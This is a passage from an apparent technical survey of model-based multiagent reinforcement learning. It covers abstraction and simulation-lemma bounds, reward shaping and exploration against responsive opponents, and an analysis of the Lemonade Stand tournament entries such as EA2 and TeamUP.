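In their example, a learner sees states 1 and 2 as the same state, A. The game moves to B with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, and otherwise to C. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. If the game starts in state 1, the first departure from A leads to B with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.52. If the two were independent, both would lead to B with probability $0.6\times0.52=0.312$. The actual probability is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, because B returns the game to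 state 1, where the probability of moving to B is again 0.6.

Weissman's bound therefore does not apply directly. Starre and colleagues replace it with a bound for weakly dependent samples. If there are $m$ coarse states and the learner has made $N$ visits, the probability that its total error exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2^{m}e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$$

With two coarse states, an error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this requires 877 visits to each state-action pair, compared with 185 for independent draws. With 48 coarse states, it requires 7,254. The bound shows only that the estimate is close to the average over the learner's past visits. A different average applies if later visits fall in different detailed states.

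To guarantee good decisions, Starre and colleagues also require the grouped states to be similar. For every action, the rewards in two grouped states may differ by at most $\eta_R$, and the probabilities of reaching any given coarse state by at most $\eta_T$. A version of R-MAX that counts in coarse states then comes close to the best achievable return, with an extra loss of at most $3g$, where

$$g=H\eta_R+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\,m$$

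and $H$ is the number of steps a good policy needs to come close to its long-run performance. The number of steps needed for learning depends on the number of coarse states, not the much larger number of detailed ones.

The penalty grows quickly, however. With 48 coarse states, ten steps, identical rewards and probabilities that differ by 0.01, the penalty is 64.8, although ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1 can earn at most 10. For the theorem to guarantee anything in this case, the probabilities would have to agree to within about 0.0015. In the lemonade example they differ by 1, because the rival always stays put in one detailed state and always moves in the other, so the theorem gives no guarantee for TeamUP's grouping.

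### Remembering what affects the agent

Another approach is to leave out whole parts of the world and remember whatever helps predict their effects. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, call this influence-based abstraction. They illustrate it with a rover driving to a goal on Mars while a satellite decides whether to compute a route for it. The satellite's decision may depend on its battery and on other rovers, but the only thing that affects the rover directly is whether a route is available.

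The agent's local state $x$ contains every variable that directly affects its rewards or observations. The influence sources $u$ are the outside variables and actions that directly affect the local state, such as the satellite's decision. The agent then needs a part of its local history, $D$, that contains everything in that history that helps to predict $u$. For the rover, this is the record of when a route was available. Averaging over the influence sources gives a transition function that mentions only local quantities:

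$$\Pr(x'\mid x,D,a_i)=\sum_{u}\Pr(x'\mid x,a_i,u)\;I(u\mid D)$$

where $I(u\mid D)$ is the probability of each value of the influence sources given the remembered history. This is the induced transition function again, with the opponents' behaviour replaced by a forecast of their effect on the agent.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if the agent uses $x$ and $D$ together as its state, the best policy in this smaller model is an exact best response in the full game. Unlike grouping, the method loses no value, even if it merges situations that are very different in the full game. The result allows the other agents to base their choices on everything they have seen, and even to learn by a method such as Q-learning.

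Sometimes $D$ is very compact. The rover keeps a route once it has one, so the whole record reduces to the time when the route arrived. After ten steps, there are 11 possible records, compared with 1,024 if the record could switch on and off freely. The 22-value counter at the gate is a similar summary.

The theorem does not show how a learner that knows nothing about its opponents could find such a summary. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that the agent knows the full model and the other agents' policies, and even then, computing the influence is hard in general. The method would also save little in the Lemonade Stand game, because both rivals' places directly affect the planner's earnings and their next moves may depend on any part of the history, which everyone can see.

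### Testing a choice of state

A designer can test a state by checking how well it predicts data that the learner has not yet used. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, show how prediction errors limit the value an agent can lose. If it plans over $h$ steps with an approximate forecast $\hat I$ instead of the true $I$, its loss is at most

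$$2h^2R\,\max_{t,D}\big\|I^t(\cdot\mid D)-\hat I^t(\cdot\mid D)\big\|_1$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute reward in one step. This limit is very cautious. With ten steps and rewards between −1 and 1, a worst-case error of 0.1 gives a limit of 20, which is the full distance between the best and worst possible totals. The maximum also covers every possible remembered history, so for large problems nobody can compute it.

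Average errors were more useful in practice. Congeduti and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast outside influences on a rover, a traffic light in a network of four junctions, and one of two firefighters protecting three houses. At several points in training, they computed the best policy for the current forecast and tested it in the full simulation. As the average error on unseen data fell, the policies received more reward. The rover's policy was close to optimal after about six passes through the training data, around the time the forecasts stopped improving.

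A designer using a table of counts could score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, with lower scores being better. Suppose that in 40 new visits to one of TeamUP's states, the rival with the 8-point rule mostly follows it, staying 22 of the 24 times it earned at least 8 and 3 of the 16 times it earned less. If earlier games showed the same proportions, a single forecast that it stays with probability 0.625 (25 of 40) scores 0.66 on average, while separate forecasts for high and low earnings score 0.37. The rival's earnings therefore belong in the state, provided the learner has enough data to use them.

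One short game rarely provides enough data for such a test. By Chakraborty and Stone's threshold with $\rho=0.05$, the learner would need 46 visits with low earnings to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between 3 in 16 and 0.625. A designer with records of many games can run the test in advance.

The forecasts must also be about something that matters to the learner. A model with only one state always predicts its next state correctly, but it is useless for choosing actions. Testing predictions of rewards or of the opponents' actual moves is safer. The test games should also include the policy the learner intends to use, since responsive opponents may behave differently towards it.

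## Planning with the learned transitions

A transition table is useful only if it leads the agent to better choices, as it can in a small game loosely modelled on the Lemonade Stand game. In each round, the agent either stays where it is or chases, which means moving to the place where it expects to earn most that round. Chasing earns 8 points. Staying earns 7, but with probability $p$ a rival starts to follow the agent from the next round. An agent with a follower earns 9 points a round by staying, and the follower never leaves.

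### Chase or stay

With a discount factor of 0.9, chasing for ever is worth $8/(1-0.9)=80$ points, and having a follower is worth 90. An agent that stays until it gains a follower earns 7 now, then has a position worth 90 with probability $p$ or faces the same situation again. Its value $V$ therefore satisfies

$$V=7+0.9\,\big[90p+(1-p)V\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{7+81p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

This exceeds 80 when $p$ is greater than 1/9. If $p$ is 0.5, staying is worth 86.4.

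A player that maximises its next reward compares 8 with 7 and chases in every round. It never gains a follower, so it never finds out what a follower is worth. Value iteration starts with the same comparison, but each update looks one round further ahead. With $p=0.5$, it switches to staying at the fourth update:

| Update | Value of chasing | Value of staying without a follower | Value of having a follower |
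|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 14.65 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 21.68 | 21.54 | 24.39 |
| 4 | 27.51 | 27.73 | 30.95 |

According to Munoz de Cote and colleagues, TeamUP differs from EA2 mainly in this kind of foresight. EA2 picks the partnership that looks most likely to succeed based on recent behaviour and does not plan over the rest of the game.

The benefit of foresight depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Staying is better when $p$, the chance of a follower, exceeds $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold is 1/99. With $\gamma=0.5$, staying brings no gain even if a follower is certain. If the game has a known end and the agent doesn't discount, staying is better with $n$ rounds left when $p$ exceeds $1/(n-1)$. In a 100-round game, that threshold is 1/99 at the start and 1/9 with ten rounds left, and staying is never better in the last two rounds. A planner with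 a fixed discount factor uses the same threshold throughout, so it may still stay to attract followers when too few rounds remain to benefit from them.

An agent can use a model of other agents without planning. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) also describes agents that predict which class of behaviour an opponent belongs to and then play a strategy prepared for that class, as BPR+ does with its library. This avoids the computation that planning requires, but the agent needs a suitable strategy in advance.

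### How accurate the estimate must be

Suppose the true value of $p$ is 0.5 and the agent estimates 0.4. It undervalues staying by about 0.7 points, but it stays anyway, so the error costs it nothing. An error matters only if it crosses 1/9:

| Estimate of $p$ | True $p$ | Agent's choice | Value of that choice | Loss against the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Stay | 86.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | Chase | 80 | 0.4 |
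| 0.1 | 0.5 | Chase | 80 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Stay | 76.2 | 3.8 |

The estimate in the second row is much closer to the truth than the one in the first, but it leads to the wrong choice. The loss is small because the two choices are worth almost the same near the threshold. The last two rows also differ in whether the agent can correct itself, because an agent that stays too readily keeps collecting evidence about followers and one that chases collects none.

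An agent often needs very little data to place its estimate of $p$ on the correct side of the threshold. If $p$ is 0.5 and the agent stays five times when it has no follower, the probability that it attracts a follower at least once is 97%. Its estimate is then at least 0.2, which is high enough. Under the concentration bound, the agent needed 185 visits to bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true value, but it doesn't need that precision here. It would need far more data if $p$ were 0.12.

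A designer who doesn't know where the thresholds lie can fall back on a general result, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far the value of a policy in the learned model can be from its value in the real game. Suppose the rewards are known and lie in a range of width $R$, and the total error in the transition probabilities is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the standard bound is then

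$$\big|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^\pi$ is the true value of policy $\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ its value in the model. A total error of $\varepsilon$ puts a probability of $\varepsilon/2$ on the wrong next states. Each such mistake can cost at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between the best and worst possible futures, and it costs this one step later, hence the factor $\gamma$. Since the model can make the same mistake at every step, the proof divides by $1-\gamma$ once more.

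If the estimated probability is 0.4 and the true one is 0.5, the total error is 0.2, because the chance of remaining without a follower is also wrong by 0.1. The rewards run from 7 to 9, so $R=2$ and the bound is 18 points, while the actual error is 0.7.

Part of the looseness comes from the way the proof adds up errors. It counts another 0.1 of misplaced probability at every step, so by the tenth step it treats the model as entirely wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the real game still have in common. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$, or 35% after ten steps in the example. Their bound is

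$$R\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}\right]$$

which gives 9.5 points. The improvement matters most for long horizons, where the standard bound can exceed the largest error that is possible at all:

| Discount factor | Actual error | Lobel and Parr's bound | Standard bound | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 9.5 | 18 | 20 |
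| 0.99 | 0.97 | 182 | 1,980 | 200 |

No better bound exists without further assumptions, because some games reach it exactly. Suppose an agent has a loyal follower, but its model gives the follower a 0.1 chance of leaving for good in each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is 90 and the model's value is 80.5, a difference of 9.5. In the chase-or-stay game, the same error in the probability only changes the average wait for a follower from 2 rounds to 2.5, at a loss of 2 points a round. An error therefore does more harm when the mistaken transition traps the agent than when it only delays it.

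Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that plans in the wrong model loses at most twice the error in value. The error is doubled because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue a poor one. For the estimate of 0.4, this limits the loss to 19 points, though the agent actually loses nothing.

### TeamUP's loop

TeamUP combines counting and planning in a short loop:

1. Before play begins, the planner gives every state-action pair a starting reward and assumes that it leads to an imaginary state. It runs value iteration on this model to get its first policy.
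2. After each round, it works out the new state $s'$ from the three players' places.
3. It adds one to the triplet count for $(s,a,s')$ and adds the round's reward to a running total for $(s,a)$. Dividing that total by the number of visits gives the pair's average reward.
4. If this was the pair's fifteenth visit, the planner recomputes the transition probabilities from the counts, runs value iteration again and follows the new policy.

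The loop resembles R-MAX, but when a pair reaches the required count, Munoz de Cote and colleagues' TeamUP recomputes every transition, while R-MAX changes only the entry that has just become known. Recomputing is necessary because TeamUP's entries go out of date when opponents change, unlike those in Brafman and Tennenholtz's joint-action table.

Suppose that in one state, staying attracts a follower on 12 of the first 15 attempts but only 5 of the next 25. If another pair then reaches 15 visits, TeamUP lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 17/40, or 0.425. An entry fixed after 15 visits would have remained at 0.8. The new estimate is still more than twice the recent rate of 0.2 because every visit has equal weight. The setting $\lambda=0.05$, which makes TeamUP's labels depend almost entirely on recent moves, does not affect the triplet counts.

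The planner also can't use the new counts until a pair triggers replanning, which each pair does only once, on its fifteenth visit. An agent that keeps using the same pair can therefore collect evidence of a change without acting on it. A full game has 99 transitions, so at most six pairs can reach 15 visits. If the agent divides its visits evenly among eight pairs, none reaches 15 and the planner never replans.

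A rule based on changes in the estimates would avoid this. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) describes a learner called LoE-AIM that counts an opponent's actions after each recent history. Against opponents who randomise, it replans when an estimated probability in a history with at least 20 visits has risen by more than 0.1 since the last plan. The same history can trigger replanning several times. Both thresholds come from informal tests, and 20 visits to one history would still be a lot in a 100-round game.

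Fifteen visits may be enough to make a good decision, depending on how close the choice is. In the chase-or-stay game, an agent with 15 records chooses wrongly if it has seen at most one success. The chance of this is about 1 in 2,000 if the true probability of success is 0.5, and about 1 in 6 if it is 0.2.

### Starting values

If all 144 state-action pairs can occur, 99 transitions must leave at least 45 of them unvisited, so much of TeamUP's play depends on its initial values. R-MAX would start by assuming the maximum reward everywhere and correct that assumption with experience. Fifteen visits to each of the 144 pairs would take 2,160 rounds, or about 22 full games. Optimism about rewards can also waste a learner's time in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, as Loftin, Saha and colleagues show in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent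 Reinforcement Learning*.

TeamUP is optimistic too, but it uses what its designers know about alliances to decide which states deserve the most optimism. They call the technique social reward shaping, and Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman had used it in the prisoner's dilemma in 2008. It assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, an advance guess at the state's long-run value:

| Situation | Number of states | Potential | With $\gamma=0.9$ |
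|---|---|---|---|
| A rival follows the planner, which is staying put or following that same rival | 15 | $12/(1-\gamma)$ | 120 |
| One rival leads and the other follows it, or the rivals follow each other | 9 | $6/(1-\gamma)$ | 60 |
| Anything else | 24 | $8/(1-\gamma)$ | 80 |

The general formulas set the three potentials to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $(R_{\max}-\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $R_{\min}$ is the smallest and $\epsilon$ is a gap. For the Lemonade Stand game, the designers chose $R_{\max}=12$, $R_{\min}=6$ and $\epsilon=4$, so $R_{\max}-\epsilon$ is 8, an equal share of the day's 24 points. Their published settings omit the planning discount factor, so the last column is only an illustration.

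A reward of 12 a day is too much to expect from most alliances. Two players who stand opposite each other average 9. The planner would earn 12 if both rivals followed it by standing in the same place opposite, but each rival would then earn only the safe value of 6 and have little reason to continue.

The high potential makes the planner more persistent in looking for an ally. Shaping adds a bonus to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

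$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the chase-or-stay game, let the potential be 80 without a follower and 120 with one. Gaining a follower then brings a bonus of $0.9\times120-80=28$, while remaining without one brings a penalty of 8. After shaping, chasing earns $8-8=0$ and staying earns $7+28p-8(1-p)=36p-1$ on average. Even a player that cared only about its next reward would therefore stay whenever $p$ exceeded 1/36, whereas without shaping it would always chase.

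A planner that looks further ahead makes the same comparison until it learns the value of having a follower. It values staying at $7+0.9\,[120p+80(1-p)]$ and chasing at 80, so its threshold is also 1/36. Once it learns that a follower yields about 9 points a round, it lowers the value of having one from 120 to 90, and the threshold rises to the correct 1/9.

In an ordinary MDP, bonuses of this form cannot change which policy is best. Each potential enters the total twice, once as $+\gamma\Phi$ when the agent arrives in a state and once as $-\Phi$ when it leaves, one step later. After discounting, the two cancel. Over an endless game, only the starting state's potential remains:

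$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's value falls by the same amount. With $p=0.5$, the value of chasing falls from 80 to 0 and the value of staying falls from 86.4 to 6.4, so the difference is still 6.4. The bonuses affect only what the agent tries while it is learning.

When opponents are responsive, the agent's first actions may have a lasting effect, because a repeated game can settle into many stable patterns and early moves influence which one the players reach. Munoz de Cote and colleagues want to use shaping to make the planner act as a leader early on, so that its opponents settle into a pattern that suits it.

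They also acknowledge that no set of potentials can be right for every opponent, because a state's value depends on every player's policy. They therefore base the extreme potentials on situations where two players already cooperate. A player is unlikely to gain in those situations by changing its behaviour alone, so the pattern should last long enough to have a predictable value. This reasoning is specific to games in which players benefit from alliances. For another game, the designer would first have to identify its stable patterns.

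### Exploration as a signal

Exploration can change what other agents do, as it did at the gate. One reason, according to Munoz de Cote and colleagues, is that opponents may mistake a random exploratory move for a deliberate one. In the Lemonade Stand game, for example, a planner that leaves its place to test another strategy may look like an unreliable partner to a rival that had just begun to follow it.

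Opponents face this problem even when nobody explores. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) studies a prisoner's dilemma with noise, in which a player sometimes executes the opposite of the move it chose. Suppose two Tit-for-Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. With the payoffs used earlier (4 for a lone defector, 0 for its victim and 3 each for cooperation), both average 2 points a round instead of 3. To the other player, an exploratory defection looks the same as an accidental one.

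Against grim trigger, a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for good. A learner that defects at random in 5% of rounds has a 64% chance of defecting at least once within 20 rounds. Chakraborty and Stone point out that the learner cannot safely identify the opponent first, because until the learner defects, grim trigger looks just like an opponent that always cooperates.

Whether to take the risk depends on how likely each opponent is. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points against either one. Defecting for ever is worth 40 against an opponent that always cooperates. Against grim trigger, the first defection earns 4 and every later round earns 1, which is worth 13 in all. If $q$ is the probability that the opponent is playing grim trigger, the test is worth making when

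$$40(1-q)+13q>30$$

or when $q$ is below about 0.37. A learner that assumed the best about every untried action would defect even if it were almost sure of facing grim trigger.

Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, built a learner around this kind of calculation. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the opponent and judges each action by its long-run contribution to expected reward, so it explores only when what it may find out justifies the risk of provoking the opponent. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their earlier experiments in the same game, in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), gave a reason not to avoid exploring altogether, because exploration significantly improved the results of a learner that modelled its opponents.

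The calculation is only as good as the list of models. Carmel and Markovitch represented opponents as finite automata, which choose an action based on their current internal state and change state in response to the other player's moves. Tit-for-Tat and grim trigger each need two states. Albrecht and Stone note that learning such an automaton is NP-complete, even approximately, so no efficient general method is known. They also list safe and efficient exploration of opponent models among the field's open problems.

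Repeated encounters with similar opponents make exploration less risky. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an auctioneer who sells to a pool of similar bidders. Nobody can withdraw a bid, but each auction starts afresh. The learner can therefore provoke one opponent, record what happens and avoid the same mistake with the next. Within a single game, their learner has the weaker guarantee that it will either keep learning about its opponent or settle on the best policy for the part it has learned. Against grim trigger, it may settle after the first defection, when the best remaining policy earns 1 point a round.

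### When a new plan changes the responses

Even if the agent explores carefully, its counts describe how opponents responded to the policy it was following at the time. Munoz de Cote and colleagues write the planner's problem as maximising its reward over its own policy, with the opponents' actions as a second term, and point out that changing the policy may change those actions. Value iteration nevertheless holds the transition table fixed while it searches for a better policy, although following that policy may make the table wrong.

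Suppose the rival in the chase-or-stay game starts to follow with probability 0.05 after the agent has stayed for one round, but with probability 0.5 after it has stayed for two or more rounds in a row. An agent that usually chases and occasionally tests one round of staying will estimate $p$ at 0.05. Since this is below 1/9, it keeps chasing and earns 80. If it stayed until it gained a follower, it could expect 84.9. TeamUP could discover this rule because its state includes the planner's last action, but it could miss a rule that required three rounds of staying.

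A different rival can prevent the agent from settling on any plan. For example, the rival might follow with probability 0.3 when the agent has mostly been chasing, but 0.05 when the agent has mostly stayed.

- While the agent chases, its occasional tests suggest that it should stay.
- Once it regularly stays, new evidence suggests that it should chase.

An agent that forgets old records quickly will alternate between chasing and staying. One that averages over its whole history switches more slowly. If it has 15 records from its chasing period, it needs about 47 rounds of staying before its estimate falls below 1/9. Whether these revisions eventually settle down depends on how the opponents adapt, which a later section discusses.

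Theory for single agents covers part of this problem. In practice, a model is most accurate for the states and actions that the agent visited often while collecting data, and a new policy may depend on others. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the simulation lemma that measures the model's average error on the data and adds a term for the difference between the old policy and the new one:

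$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how differently the two policies choose actions, as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in any state. If the agent collected its data by flipping a coin between chasing and staying, and its new policy is always to stay, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is $\ln 2$. With rewards in a range of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the extra term is about 471 points, although the discounted returns of any two policies in the game can differ by at most 20.

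The size of that term reflects how quickly errors can accumulate over a long plan. Luo and colleagues report that some methods therefore use their models to look fewer than ten steps ahead. But the lemma assumes that the real transition probabilities are the same under both policies. It allows for an agent having too few records of some situations, which the agent could correct by collecting more. When opponents respond to the policy itself, the agent can't collect the records it needs until it has tried the new policy for long enough to see how they react.

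## Results from the Lemonade Stand tournaments

In December 2009, nine teams from Yahoo and from universities including Rutgers, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton entered programs in the first Lemonade Stand tournament. No team knew how the other programs would play. Each of the 84 possible trios of programs played several 100-day games, and each program was in 28 of the trios.

Before the tournament, its organiser, Martin Zinkevich, ran a trial in which a program that chose one place and never moved beat various sophisticated AI programs. He told the competitors about this result. Pujara of Yahoo used it in an entry that stayed in one place until its earnings fell too low, and the entry tied for second. A stationary player does well because a rival can easily predict its position and stand opposite.

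Zinkevich and colleagues counted how often two players stood opposite each other, which they call stable cooperation. They also counted how often a player earned less than the safe value of 6, as happens when its rivals stand on either side of it. The 2010 column is for the second tournament, which also had nine entrants.

| Share of rounds | Random play | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players stand opposite each other | 22.9% | 67.6% | 96.7% |
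| Someone earns less than 6 | 41.7% | 14.8% | 1.6% |

Programs by different designers could find partners without communicating. They did not necessarily learn to do so. For example, if one program never moves and another always moves opposite a stationary player, the two will cooperate from the second day. The rankings in both tournaments stay the same if one counts only the points from rounds with stable cooperation.

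### How EA2 chose a partner

EA2 won the first tournament with 8.62 points a day. Like TeamUP, it measures how closely each rival resembles a player that never moves or one that follows others. Sykulski and colleagues worked out what each role earns against ideal versions of these types, and EA2 uses the results to choose its own role:

| The two rivals | Points from staying put | Points from following |
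|---|---|---|
| One stays put, one moves at random | 8 | 9 |
| One follows, one moves at random | 9 | 8 |
| Both stay put | 8 | 9 |
| Both follow | 12 | 8 |
| One stays put, one follows | 7.5 | 6 |

EA2 also has rules for breaking up other partnerships. If Bob is following Candy but Candy keeps moving, EA2 stands where Candy stood the day before. Bob moves opposite that place and ends up opposite EA2. If Bob and Candy already stand opposite each other, EA2 first stands in the same place as whichever of them is more inclined to follow, which cuts that player's earnings to 6. It then moves to a position that rewards the player for leaving. EA2 loses nothing by the first step, because it would earn 6 anywhere on the island.

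All these rules react to rivals' recent behaviour, without the planning ahead that TeamUP does.

Sykulski and colleagues tested EA2 against ten pairs of opponents. It averaged between 8.64 and 8.93 against nine pairs, but only 6.84 against Pujara's program and RL3, the Rutgers entry. RL3 can stay put, follow, or try to trap stationary players between two stands. In these games it seems to have moved opposite Pujara's program before EA2 did, and EA2 could not separate them. EA2 stayed put for the first five days of every game, and its designers identified this opening as a weakness.

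### TeamUP's re-run of the first tournament

Munoz de Cote and colleagues later reran the first tournament with TeamUP in place of Brown University's program, which would have needed several weeks of computation.

| Program | Main behaviour | Original score | Score with TeamUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamUP | Plans with learned transitions | – | 8.58 |
| EA2 | Stays put or follows, depending on its rivals | 8.62 | 8.46 |
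| RL3 | Stays put, follows or traps a stationary player | 8.51 | 8.43 |
| Pujara | Stays put until earnings fall too low | 8.52 | 8.41 |
| Waugh | Modified fictitious play | 8.20 | 8.15 |
| ACT-R | Switches between staying and following | 8.15 | 7.94 |
| Schapire | Modified fictitious play | 7.75 | 7.60 |
| Brown | Bayesian and regret-based methods | 7.67 | – |
| FrozenPontiac | Modified fictitious play | 7.58 | 7.54 |
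| Kuhlmann | Moves at random | 6.99 | 6.96 |

The standard errors were 0.0098 for TeamUP, 0.0090 for EA2 and 0.0055 for RL3. TeamUP led EA2 by 0.12, or 12 points over a 100-day game. This lead is more than six times the sum of their standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. TeamUP's 8.58 is lower than EA2's original 8.62, but the two programs earned these scores against different sets of competitors. The average score is always 8, so a strong newcomer lowers the other programs' scores.

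Munoz de Cote and colleagues also show that, against several combinations of opponents, TeamUP spent 85 to 95% of rounds in the states it aimed for, in which at least one rival follows it. Its partner was usually EA2 or RL3, which consistently followed it, while the remaining player tended to stand near the partner and far from TeamUP. This gave TeamUP the largest share of the three players.

In one game, EA2 followed TeamUP while ACT-R kept switching strategy because its earnings were low. TeamUP occasionally moved opposite ACT-R, apparently to draw both rivals to the other side of the island, where they would have to share customers.

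### What the re-run can establish

The same four researchers designed EA2 and TeamUP, and they added TeamUP after analysing the other entrants. The re-run therefore shows that TeamUP could beat opponents its designers had studied, which is an easier test than the original entrants faced. TeamUP also had at least one of its usual partners, EA2 and RL3, in 13 of its 28 trios.

Leaving out Brown's program probably matters less. With ten programs, each would play in 36 trios, eight of them including Brown's. To lose its lead, TeamUP would have to score about 0.4 points a day less than EA2 in those eight.

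It is harder to tell which part of TeamUP produced the gain. Munoz de Cote and colleagues credit its ability to learn how opponents react and plan accordingly, but they did not measure how accurately it predicted the next state. They also did not test a version that had the same states and starting values but did not learn transitions. The 85 to 95% figure does not show that this learning produced the gain, because a program that stands still may also attract a follower for most of the game.

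TeamUP's timing suggests that its starting values account for much of its performance. It does not replan until it has visited some state-action pair 15 times, so for at least the first 15 days it acts on values its designers chose. *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies* (Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, 2011) reports that many matches are settled in the first several rounds. In those matches, TeamUP would have found its partner before it used any transition counts. The counts could still have helped it keep the partner or exploit the third player.

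### Levels of reasoning

Wunder and colleagues explain the scores differently, by how many steps of reasoning a program's behaviour reflects. A Level 0 player ignores its rivals. Each day it stays put with some fixed probability and otherwise moves at random. A Level 1 player plays the best response to Level 0 players, and a Level 2 player plays the best response to a mixture of Levels 0 and 1.

Suppose one rival never moves and the other moves at random. A player that stands $a$ places from the stationary rival, where $a$ is at least 1, expects to earn

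$$V(a)=6+a-\frac{a^2}{12}$$

This is 8.25 at a distance of three places and reaches its maximum of 9 at six places, directly opposite. If both rivals sometimes move, the best place lies between the points opposite each of them. When Bob stays put with probability $X$ and Candy with probability $Y$, the weight on the point opposite Bob is

$$\frac{X(1-Y)}{X(1-Y)+Y(1-X)}$$

With $X=0.9$ and $Y=0.5$, the weight is 0.9, so a Level 1 player stands almost opposite Bob, the steadier rival.

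Against two Level 1 players, the best response is to stand still. Each of them sees the other moving, treats the stationary player as the more reliable partner, and moves opposite it. Players that reason at higher levels therefore stay still longer, which helps explain why Pujara's simple program did so well.

To estimate each entrant's level, Wunder and colleagues compared its scores against idealised players with the scores of players of known level. The estimated level accounted for 77% of the variation in tournament scores in 2009 but only 34% in 2010. TeamUP, which entered the 2010 tournament, had an estimated level of 2.83. A player at that level stays put if it starts in a good position. If it starts in a poor one, it stays with probability 0.83 and otherwise moves opposite a rival.

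They then added two players with simple rules to both fields and ran the tournaments again:

| Program | Score and rank in 2009 field | Score and rank in 2010 field |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, modified to move opposite a rival quickly | 8.72 (1st) | 7.80 (10th) |
| Level 2.975 | 8.10 (5th) | 8.30 (1st) |
| EA2 | 8.56 (2nd) | – |
| TeamUP | – | 8.25 (2nd) |
| Pujara | 8.48 (4th) | 8.17 (4th) |

In each year's field of entrants, a rule that learned no transition table beat the best real entrant. But the rule that won in one year did poorly in the other, because the 2010 entrants were more patient. Wunder and colleagues had all the entries available when they ran these tests, and they acknowledge that choosing the right level without that information is "a serious challenge".

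The 2010 re-run is better evidence for TeamUP than its designers' own test because a rival group ran it and the field included newcomers from Alberta, Arizona and Georgia Tech (Zinkevich, 2011). TeamUP placed first of nine entrants, but only 0.06 ahead of the second. It did well in both years' fields, unlike either of the added rules. That might be a benefit of learning, but Pujara's program also did well both times and was only 0.08 behind TeamUP in 2010.

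### Uneven beaches and longer memories

In 2011, Zinkevich changed the game so that some places had two or three times as many customers as others, in a pattern that changed only between games. The players shared 144 points a day on average, or 48 each. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2012), in *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning*, report that their Rutgers program won with 50.4. An entry under the name of Archie Chapman, one of the designers of EA2 and TeamUP, came seventh of eight with 45.9.

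The winning program used a model of how typical players reason. Wunder and colleagues describe a fuller version that, before the first day, predicts three places where the players are likely to settle and estimates what each is worth over the whole game. If two players want the best place, it compares what it would lose by waiting with what it would gain if the other player gives way. These predictions rely mostly on knowledge of earlier entrants. The program could learn little during a game, because players had to erase their memory after each one and often settled into their positions within a few moves.

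The reasoning level of a program's first move, the level of its later moves and its patience together predicted its 2011 score well, with an $R^2$ of 0.83. However, a close fit is easy to obtain with three features and only eight programs.

Chapman looked back on these results in a talk, *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, at the July 2012 workshop *The Future of Small-Scale Multi-agent Competitions*. In the abstract, Chapman concludes that a model's predictive accuracy matters more than its realism or precision. Simple rules can therefore do as well as detailed models of how opponents think. This fits the early success of EA2's two ideal types and their weaker prospects on an uneven island, where the place opposite a rival may have few customers. But the abstract gives no accuracy figures, so the claim rests on an experienced designer's judgement rather than a test.

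For the fourth competition, The Lemonade Stand Game's *Draft Rules of the Tournament* (2012) let programs keep their memory for about 180,000 rounds. In that many rounds, TeamUP would visit each of its 144 state-action pairs 1,250 times on average, compared with less than once in a single game. But the opponents and customers would keep changing, and Wunder pointed out that experience from one such game does not apply directly to the next.

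### Later tests

Mazliah and Gal ran a separate tournament with the 2009 and 2010 entries, using games of only 30 rounds (*Coordination in Multi-Player Human-Computer Groups*). EA2 won. With its published settings, TeamUP could have replanned at most once in such a short game.

Mazliah and Gal then had 56 students play against EA2. It scored significantly more than students who had practised only with other people. Students who had practised with programs did about as well as EA2, and they stayed put and followed more often than those who had practised only with people.

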